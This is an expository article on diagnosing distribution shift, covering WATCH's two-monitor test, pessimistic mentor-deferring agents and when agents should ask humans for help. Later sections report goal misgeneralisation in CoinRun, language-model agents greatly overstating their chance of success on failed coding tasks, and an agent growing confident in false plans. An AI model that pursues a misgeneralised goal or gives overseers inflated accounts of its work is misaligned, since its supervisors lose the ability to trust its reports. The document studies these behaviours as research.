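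To test the theory, Hinder and colleagues used eight learning methods and eleven datasets in which they controlled both the inputs and the relation. Covariate shift alone significantly reduced accuracy in nearly every case. They also trained models on data from both periods together. These models were less accurate than models trained without drift when the shift was a concept shift, but there was mostly no clear difference when it was a covariate shift. Decision trees and k-nearest neighbours benefited most from training on both sets of inputs, while three simpler methods, including two with straight boundaries, did not.

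### Hidden contexts

Suppose a learner in the example with two inputs records only x₂. In the first period the outcome is positive when x₂ is negative, and in the second it is positive when x₂ is positive. For this learner, the relation between input and outcome has reversed, which is concept shift. The same change is covariate shift for a learner that also records x₁.

Widmer and Kubat (1996) studied changes of this kind in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. A hidden context is an unrecorded circumstance that affects how the recorded inputs relate to the outcome. For example, the best rules for predicting the weather may depend on the season. Another example comes from a system Kubat had built to move work away from overloaded computers. The system could observe only how many tasks were waiting for each processor and disk. Whether a given queue meant a computer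 was overloaded depended on the kind of work, which the system didn't record.

Suppose z is the hidden variable. The relation that the learner observes is an average over the values of z:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

This average can change because the effect of z changes or because z becomes more or less common. Suppose the unrecorded immune disorder, which raises the risk of sepsis from 5% to 30%, spreads from 10% of the hospital's patients to 40%. The average risk then rises from 7.5% to 15%. The hospital's records would show that the risk had doubled for every kind of patient it can distinguish, although the risk had not changed either for patients with the disorder or for those without it.

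Case B could have the same explanation. Suppose the outcome is always x² + z plus noise, and the unrecorded z was 0 throughout training and is 1 afterwards. The full relation never changes, but the recorded data are exactly those of case B. Like Clements and Hendry's switch, a hidden variable that changes at the right moment can explain any concept shift, and no test on the recorded inputs and outcomes can rule out such a variable.

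The data sometimes contain clues. Suppose z was 1 for 10% of cases in training and is 1 for 50% afterwards, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcomes form two bands in both periods, one around x² and the other around x² + 1, and only the share of cases in each band changes. This suggests that a hidden group has become more common. The sepsis records can't provide such a clue because each outcome is either yes or no. A group of patients who all have a 7.5% risk produces the same records as a mixture of patients with risks of 5% and 30%.

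An old relation that returns is another clue. Widmer and Kubat built FLORA, a family of algorithms that learn from a window of recent examples. One version treats a sharp fall in accuracy, or a sudden large increase in the complexity of its description of the examples, as a sign of possible change. It then shortens the window by a fifth to discard old examples. Another version also stores earlier descriptions and tries them again when it detects a possible change. If a stored description works well again every winter, a recurring circumstance such as the season is a better explanation than a new, unrelated change each time.

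Widmer and Kubat acknowledge that the algorithm can only guess when a change has occurred. Its second warning sign is also ambiguous, because a description may become complicated when the available language is too simple for the concept.

### Reading a cause from two monitors

A more recent method tries to identify the type of shift while a model is in use. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to distinguish harmless covariate shift, severe covariate shift and concept shift. It uses two sequential tests based on betting against exchangeability:

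1. Calculate the deployed model's errors on labelled data held back from training.
2. Run an input-only monitor, which scores each new input by its distance from its nearest neighbours and ignores outcomes.
3. Run a main monitor on the model's errors. At first, it compares each new error with all the old ones equally.
4. When the input-only monitor's capital passes a threshold, train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Use its output to estimate the density ratio, which is how much more common each kind of input has become.
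5. From then on, use these ratios as weights when comparing a new error with the old ones.

With equal numbers of old and new inputs, an engineer can estimate the density ratio by dividing the classifier's probability that an input is new by its probability that the input is old. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, such inputs are about four times as common as before.

The main monitor then calculates a weighted p-value for each new error v:

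p = Σ wᵢ [1(vᵢ > v) + u × 1(vᵢ = v)]

The sum runs over the old errors and the new one, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. The term 1(vᵢ > v) is 1 if the error vᵢ is larger than the new error v and 0 otherwise. The random number u breaks ties as in the unweighted test. A large new error gives a p-value near 0.

Suppose the hospital has held back records of 900 younger patients, for whom the model's errors were all below 2, and 100 older patients, for whom its errors were spread evenly between 0 and 10. The hospital now admits only older patients, and the model's error for one of them is 5. Only about 5% of the held-back errors are larger, so an unweighted monitor would flag the new error as unusual. The right weights remove the younger patients from the comparison. About half of the older patients' errors are larger than 5, so the p-value is about 0.5 and the weighted monitor would not flag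 the error.

If the relationbetween inputs and outcomes hasn't changed and the weights are right, the weighted p-values should be uniform and the main monitor should rarely raise an alarm. Prinster and colleagues interpret the two monitors together.

| Input-only monitor | Main monitor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| no alarm | no alarm | no sign of a shift |
| alarm | no alarm | covariate shift that the weights can correct |
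| alarm | alarm | covariate shift too severe to correct |
| no alarm | alarm | concept shift |

### How quickly and how selectively it responds

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on data about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. They created concept shifts by altering the outcomes according to some of the inputs, and compared the main monitor with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for tracking loss. The loss measured whether an outcome fell outside a prediction interval meant to contain 90% of outcomes. Both methods allowed at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table gives the average number of new cases before detection.

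| Data | Main monitor of WATCH | Loss tracking |
|---|---|---|
| medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast on every dataset. The weights don't explain this advantage, since an ordinary exchangeability test took 115, 192 and 170 cases. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers allowed eventual false alarms, on average at least 20,000 cases apart. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for a version of loss tracking that checks after every case.

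The weights reduced unnecessary alarms when shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the people in the medical data became younger and better educated, which made their spending easier to predict. The ordinary test raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals now contained more than 90% of outcomes. WATCH narrowed the intervals and, on average, did not reach its alarm threshold. In experiments with mildly altered images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary test. It missed slightly more harmful shifts than the ordinary test when the images were mildly altered, but fewer when they were severely altered.

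In a separate test of diagnosing shifts in the medical data, the two monitors followed the expected pattern for each of three cases: a harmless covariate shift, a severe covariate shift and a concept shift. The researchers averaged the monitors' paths over 200 runs, so the result doesn't show how often a single run would have identified the type of shift correctly.

### What the two monitors leave out

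The four patterns don't include a model that has always been wrong. In case C, neither monitor should raise an alarm, so an engineer would still need residual checks or a comparison with simulated data to find the misfit.

WATCH also can't determine whether a wrong hypothesis class contributed to a failure after the inputs moved. In cases A and D, no old input resembles the new ones, so there are no comparable old errors and a good classifier gives each new case almost all the weight. Prinster and colleagues' procedure is designed to set the p-value close to 0 here, since the prediction interval would have to include every possible outcome. Both monitors would therefore raise alarms in case A, where the quadratic is right, and in case D, where the line is useless. The alarms don't show whether the class was adequate, though treating such inputs as risky may be sensible.

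The table can also give the wrong diagnosis when two shifts happen at once. Suppose the hospital starts to admit slightly younger patients just as a new microbe appears. The input-only monitor responds to the change in age, and the main monitor responds to the microbe. In the table, this pattern indicates a covariate shift too severe to correct, although the change in age is harmless and the microbe is the real problem.

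The reverse mistake can occur if the input-only monitor is too slow or fails to detect the relevant change. Then only the main monitor raises an alarm, which looks like concept shift. A hidden context produces the same pattern if the recorded inputs don't change.

The density ratio may also be wrong, and because the main monitor tests it together with the relation of outcome to input, a wrong ratio can raise an alarm. Prinster and colleagues showed this with old and new inputs that a straight boundary couldn't separate. The main monitor raised an alarm when they estimated the ratio with logistic regression, which draws such a boundary, but not when they used a neural network. The relation of outcome to input was the same in both runs. The alarm came from a wrong hypothesis class inside the monitor, not from the deployed model or the shift.

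WATCH's mathematical limit on false alarms is only approximate in practice. Once the weighting starts, WATCH compares every new error with the same fixed set of old errors, so the p-values are no longer strictly independent. Prinster and colleagues point out that the guarantee then requires either fresh labelled data for each comparison or a set of old errors large enough to represent their distribution exactly.

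### Evidence that can separate the causes

An operator who wants a firmer diagnosis has to collect evidence that the monitors don't use. The example of the curve and the line shows which checks could help. The table compares case B, where the curve rises by 1, with case D, where the inputs move to [1, 2], and adds a case with both changes. All figures are squared errors beyond noise. The last row assumes equal amounts of data from the two periods.

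| Check | Case B: curve rises | Case D: inputs move | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| old line on the new data | 1.006 | 1.339 | 4.339 |
| line refitted to the new data | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| old line on new outcomes for old inputs | 1.006 | 0.006 | 1.006 |
| one quadratic fitted to both periods | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Refitting the line works equally well in all three cases. That shows some line fits the new data, so more noise can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show why the old line failed.

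Old test data can show that the class was already too simple. In cases B and D, the line's errors had a clear pattern on [0, 1] before anything changed. This proves that the line was wrong, but not that it caused the later failure. In case B, almost all of the new error comes from the rise of the curve. Error-free results on old data don't prove that the class was adequate either, since the classifier with a straight boundary made no errors until x₁ changed sign.

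New outcomes for old kinds of input are more informative. An engineer could choose ten inputs from [0, 1] after the alarm and observe their outcomes. If the curve has risen, the old line will be too low by 1 on average. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, this gap is about 25 times its standard error, so ten outcomes are enough. If only the inputs have moved, the old line will fit outcomes on [0, 1] as well as before. This check also detects the rise when both changes happen together, a case WATCH would classify as severe covariate shift.

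Such outcomes may be impossible to obtain. A hospital that no longer treats young patients could ask another hospital for recent records, but patients there may differ in other ways. An economist can't observe how unemployment would behave today under the conditions of 1965.

A richer model can help tell a changed world from a wrong model if it fits the data from both periods. In case D, one quadratic fits both, so the data can be explained without a change in the relation. In case B, no function of x, however flexible, can have an average squared error below 0.25, because the same inputs have different outcomes in the two periods.

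But a rival can be too flexible when the old and new inputs don't overlap. If both changes happen at once, a function that equals x² below 1 and x² + 1 above 1 fits all the data. A large neural network could approximate this function, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the relation had never changed. The quadratic can't jump at 1, so it leaves an error of 0.0625, about six times the variance of the noise. A useful rival therefore has to be flexible enough to include a plausible stable relation, but restricted enough to fit badly if the relation has changed. Choosing one requires knowledge of the subject, because the data contain no old outcomes above 1 to compare with the new ones.

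Only new measurements can confirm a hidden context. If the hospital starts testing patients for the immune disorder, it may find that 40% have it, with a 30% risk of sepsis for them and 5% for everyone else. This accounts for the current average of 15%, but the earlier average of 7.5% still has two explanations. Perhaps only 10% of patients used to have the disorder, and it has become more common. Or perhaps 40% always had it, but their risk has risen from 11.25% to 30%. Stored blood samples from earlier patients could distinguish the two by showing how common the disorder was then.

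## Which response each fault calls for, and what the wrong one costs

Stored blood samples might show that the immune disorder has become more common. The hospital could then add the disorder to its model as an input and keep training on its old records. If the samples show instead that the disorder has become more dangerous, the old outcomes for patients with the disorder are out of date, and a model trained on those outcomes would understate the risk. The table lists the usual response to each fault.

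| Fault | Repair | When to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift to inputs that the training data cover | none if the class fits, otherwise reweight the training data | no need |
| Covariate shift to inputs unlike any in training | collect outcomes for the new inputs | until there are enough of them |
| Label shift | adjust the base rates | until the new rates are known |
| Concept shift | relearn from data collected after the change | until the new model is accurate |
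| Misspecified class | change the class, for example by adding an input | wherever the errors matter, until the class changes |

### When the repair does not fit the fault

Adjusting the base rates leaves the model as it is. The operator multiplies each predicted probability by the change in how common that outcome is, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

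In the earlier screening example, where the disease spread from 5% to 20% of people, this formula gives the 69% chance that someone who tests positive is ill. The clinic can make this correction without waiting for new outcomes.

Correcting for label shift does harm if the test's specificity has instead fallen to about 77%. Suppose the clinic treats anyone who is more likely than not to be ill. Under either explanation, 260 out of 1,000 people test positive. If the clinic wrongly assumes label shift, it treats all 260, although only 45 are ill. If it wrongly assumes that specificity has fallen, it treats nobody, although 180 of the 260 are ill.

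In case D, the wrong repair can look successful. After the inputs move to [1, 2], refitting the line gives 3x − 13/6 and brings the squared error back down from 241/180 to 1/180. If the inputs then return to [0, 1], the new line is too low everywhere, by 1 on average, and the error is 241/180 again. At x = 0 it predicts about −2.17, while the true value is 0. An engineer who treats case D as concept shift will have to refit the line every time the inputs move, and the predictions will be far off until enough new outcomes arrive. A quadratic fitted to all the data would not need refitting.

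The opposite confusion also causes errors, because the old data are still valid in case D, where they help to fit the quadratic, but out of date in case B, where the curve rises by 1. An engineer who mistakes case B for a misspecified class might switch to quadratics and train on both periods together. With equal amounts of data from each period, the result is x² + 1/2, which is too low by 1/2 on every new input. A quadratic trained only on the new data would have almost no error.

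Relearning after a harmless covariate shift does less damage, but it discards good data. Weighting made the quadratic worse in the earlier example for the same reason.

### An agent that plans for the worst

All these repairs begin after someone has noticed a problem. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is cautious even when nothing seems wrong. It is an idealised Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's next action. The agent also has a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place.

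The agent's β sets how pessimistic it is and is unrelated to the β that measures a robot's situational confidence.

1. Rank the world-models by posterior probability, and take them from the top until their total exceeds β, which might be 95%. These are the plausible models.
2. Score every plan by the lowest expected reward it has under any plausible model. Choose the plan with the highest score, and call that score Y.
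3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from the posterior. Calculate X, the expected reward if that mentor acted in that world.
4. Let the real mentor act if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount Z, or if Y is zero. Otherwise, follow the chosen plan.

Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%. At β = 95%, the first two are plausible. An untried plan is worth 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 and 0.5. An agent maximising average reward would try the new plan. The pessimistic agent compares each plan's lowest value, 0.1 and 0.5, and keeps to the familiar plan. If the random draw suggests that the mentor would achieve 0.8, the agent asks the mentor when Z is below 0.3. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, that happens 15% of the time.

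Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity could recognise. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E

Here w_E is the prior probability of a world that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. If w_E is 0.001, a β of 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 90%, but a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing because the formula gives a negative number.

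The main attraction of the result is that the designer doesn't need to know what E is. Until E happens, the true world and its altered copy predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If the true world keeps enough probability, the copy stays among the plausible models. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, asks for help.

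### When the true world is not among the models

The argument depends on the agent continuing to assign some probability to the true world. Cohen and Hutter show that this probability rarely falls far below its starting value, using the same kind of inequality that limits false alarms in tests based on betting. A world outside the class starts at probability zero, so the proof gives no protection. The proof that the agent eventually stops asking also requires the true world to be in the class, because it relies on all the plausible models coming to predict the true world's behavior.

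If the class is wrong, the agent may stop asking the mentor for help even though it hasn't learned what it needs. The posterior often concentrates on the least bad model. Once that model has more than β of the probability, it is the only plausible one, so the worst case is whatever it predicts. The random draw in step 3 also nearly always picks it. Within a single model, no mentor can do better than the best available plan, so X cannot exceed Y and the agent almost never asks. From the outside, this agent looks the same as one that has learned everything it needs.

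For example, suppose the benefit of a drug at dose x is x − x², the mentor has only ever given doses between 0 and 0.4, and all the agent's world-models are straight lines. With plenty of data, the plausible lines are all close to 0.6x + 0.03, so even the most pessimistic one predicts that the highest possible dose, 1, is best, with a benefit of about 0.63. The true benefit at that dose is zero. The lines predict a benefit of at most about 0.27 from the mentor's doses, so the agent sees no reason to ask the mentor. An agent that considered quadratics would learn from the same data that the best dose is 0.5.

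The class doesn't have to contain the exact truth to prevent this mistake. Suppose it also contains a model, with a prior probability of 10%, in which the benefit follows the line up to a dose of 0.4 and is zero at higher doses. The mentor's doses fit both models equally well, so this model's probability stays at 10%. At β = 95% the agent must count it as plausible, so it chooses a dose of 0.4, which has a true benefit of 0.24. This fits Cohen's reply to Demski that a learner needs only a good enough hypothesis. But someone has to make sure the class includes such a pessimistic model.

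Cohen and Hutter do this by including every world-model up to a given level of complexity. They argue that a large enough class makes their assumption harmless, but they acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when the class is very simple. A very simple class is also the most likely to leave out the true world-model.

### Asking for help after the mistake

Agents that run on real computers need rules that take less computation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared several in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In testing, the coin appeared in random places and the agent often jumped over it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stays skilful but pursues a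 goal that matched the intended one only in training.

At each step the agent could ask an expert to choose its next action. The expert was another agent, trained with the coin in random places. The researchers ran every rule on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin at a given rate of asking.

| Rule for asking | Result |
|---|---|
| uncertainty about which action to take, measured in five ways | better than never asking, with no significant difference between the five |
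| anomaly detector on the game's images | barely better than the uncertainty rules |
| anomaly detector on the agent's internal features | clearly better than the uncertainty rules |
| asking at random | significantly better than the uncertainty rules and about as good as the anomaly detectors |

The uncertainty rules did badly because they prompted the agent to ask for help at the wrong time. It seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Random requests brought in the expert early enough to help.

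To find out what a good rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. Both did far better than the others. The rule that used the game's images triggered requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and on none when it wasn't. The rule that used the agent's internal features triggered them on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges, where the coin often happened to be.

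The researchers conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. In training, an agent that ran right would reach the coin without recognising it. They inferred this indirectly, from the behaviour of a rule trained on those features. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the features would be a more direct test. If their explanation is right, this is another hidden context. Moving the coin is a covariate shift for a learner that receives the coin's position, but when the features omit that position, the relation between the features and the best action changes. No rule based only on those features could detect the misplaced coin, and retraining the agent's final layer would not repair the fault.

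*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for the harder problem of learning when to ask an expert for help without access to one during training.

### A robot that asks too often

A rule can miss fewer failures by requesting help more often, but the supervisor then gets more needless requests. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, measured both for a robot arm in a toy kitchen. A model controlled the arm by turning camera images and an instruction, such as "lift the carrot", into movements. An expert labelled each step of the recordings as needing help if the robot's next action would not advance the task.

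They compared two kinds of trigger. With the conformal trigger, the robot asked for help whenever the model's uncertainty passed a threshold, set on familiar data so that the robot would miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The other trigger was a small neural network trained on the expert's labels to recognise patterns in the uncertainty. They tested both in familiar scenes and in scenes with moved or previously unseen objects. The table converts their average scores for the entropy-based conformal trigger into approximate numbers per 1,000 steps.

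| Scenes | Trigger | Needed help, asked | Needed help, did not ask | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | conformal | 220 | 50 | 470 |
| familiar | trained network | 210 | 60 | 50 |
| changed | conformal | 320 | 110 | 390 |
| changed | trained network | 180 | 250 | 70 |

In the changed scenes, the conformal trigger caught 75% of the steps that needed help, compared with 43% for the trained network. But it asked for help on about 71% of all steps, and more than half of those requests were unnecessary. A robot that asked equally often at random would have caught almost as many of the steps that needed help, about 310 of 430 (72%).

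The conformal trigger raised more false alarms in familiar scenes than after the shift, so the shift did not cause them. But it did break the trigger's guarantee, because the trigger now missed 25% of the steps that needed help. Karli and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires test data like the data used to set the threshold. The trained network remained selective after the shift but missed over half the steps that needed help.

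Which trigger is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the changed scenes, the conformal trigger caught about 140 more steps that needed help than the trained network did, but it also made about 320 more needless requests. It is the better choice if missing a step that needs help is more than about 2.3 times as bad as making a needless request. That may be true for a robot holding a pot of hot water, but not for one that can try again to lift a carrot.

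### Language-model agents

Language-model agents can ask too many questions in a task and still miss ones they need to ask. In HiL-Bench, the benchmark with missing instructions, Trinh and colleagues also measured what share of an agent's questions were relevant. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 35% of the missing points, and only 26% of its questions were about a missing point. Agents also had to start the work before they could notice most of the missing points. On the database tasks, the same model uncovered 61% of them when it could explore the database, but only 11% with just the task description.

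*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask for help even when doing so is certain to lower their score.

When a model does not ask, its stated confidence may give no warning either. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks. Agents that reviewed finished work by the same model gave these average estimates:

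| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the methods tested, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a system that deferred only below 70% would not have deferred in any of those cases. Confidence often fell during a run, but it fell about equally in successful and failed runs. It fell in 97% of Claude's runs, so a system that asked whenever confidence fell would have asked in almost all of them.

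Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the share of failures with confidence estimates of 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. But the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by about the same amount for good and bad work, so the model became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. Kaddour and colleagues found signs that the other two models did get better at this, but the differences were not statistically significant.

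Failing agents can also grow more confident. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, built an agent that reconsiders its next action whenever its stated confidence is below a threshold. Reconsidering raised its confidence, often by more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. This is partly because successful runs tended to start with high confidence, so it had less room to rise. But Zhang and colleagues warn that reconsidering sometimes made the agent confident in a false plan. Reconsidering still helped overall, since the full method raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 64% to 74%. But it would be a poor way to decide when to call a human, because the agent might regain its confidence when it needed help.

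Confidence moved in a more useful direction in a study of web research and expert-level questions. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's final confidence with its average over the first 70% of the run. Final confidence was 15 points above that average in correct runs and 6 points below it in incorrect ones. It separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through a run no signal the study tested did better than 0.60. Agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was about a plan they later dropped. The researchers recommend waiting until the end and restarting if confidence is low. This works for a search, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing, but it is too late for an agent that has already paid the wrong person.

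An agent's stated confidence may also add little beyond much simpler information. Lin and colleagues found that it did not consistently predict reliability better than the number of steps taken so far. They also found that averaging over whole runs can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a run.

Training can improve the signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at them. It did not learn to recognise which attempts at the same task would fail. An operator could use such a signal to assign hard tasks to people from the start, but not to decide when to step in during an attempt.

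### When a mistake cannot be undone

One reply to concerns about over-deference is that if mistakes are permanent, the system should defer on every alarm and use diagnosis only to decide when it can stop deferring. Let c be the loss from asking and C the loss from an error that asking would prevent. Asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of such an error is above c/C. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as a question, the system should ask whenever that probability is above 0.01%, and almost any alarm meets that threshold.

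Small risks also accumulate. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model the chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of the chances at every step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding it at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any agent either constantly asks a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their agent can avoid both outcomes only when the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class.

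The reply is convincing about what to do first after an alarm, but it does not help when there is no alarm, as in case C, or when the alarm comes after the mistake, as in CoinRun. For these failures, someone has to check for a wrong model before anything seems to have gone wrong.

Deciding when to stop deferring is also harder than the reply suggests. The system can resume at once if the shift was harmless, or after collecting enough outcomes if the inputs were new. If the hypothesis class is wrong, more data of the same kind will never be enough, yet the system may stop asking anyway. The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues asks when a situation is far from those it has already asked about. Suppose it asks a doctor about a patient without the immune disorder, and the doctor advises against antibiotics. The next patient has the disorder but identical records. The distance between the two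 is zero, so the agent doesn't ask and withholds antibiotics that this patient needs. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations, which is false in this case.

Deferring to a supervisor also helps only if the supervisor knows better than the system. An ordinary doctor can recognise that a patient is unusually old and adjust the prediction. After a new microbe appears, the doctor's experience may be as out of date as the model, and the hospital may need a specialist or a laboratory test instead. The cause of the fault therefore affects whom the system should ask and how long it should keep asking.

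Finally, supervisors have limited time. Suppose one person oversees several of the kitchen robots in changed scenes and can answer only 200 requests per 1,000 steps, chosen at random from those the robots make. With the conformal trigger, about 90 of those answers would go to steps that needed help, compared with about 146 with the trained network, even though the network catches far fewer such steps when the supervisor can answer every request.
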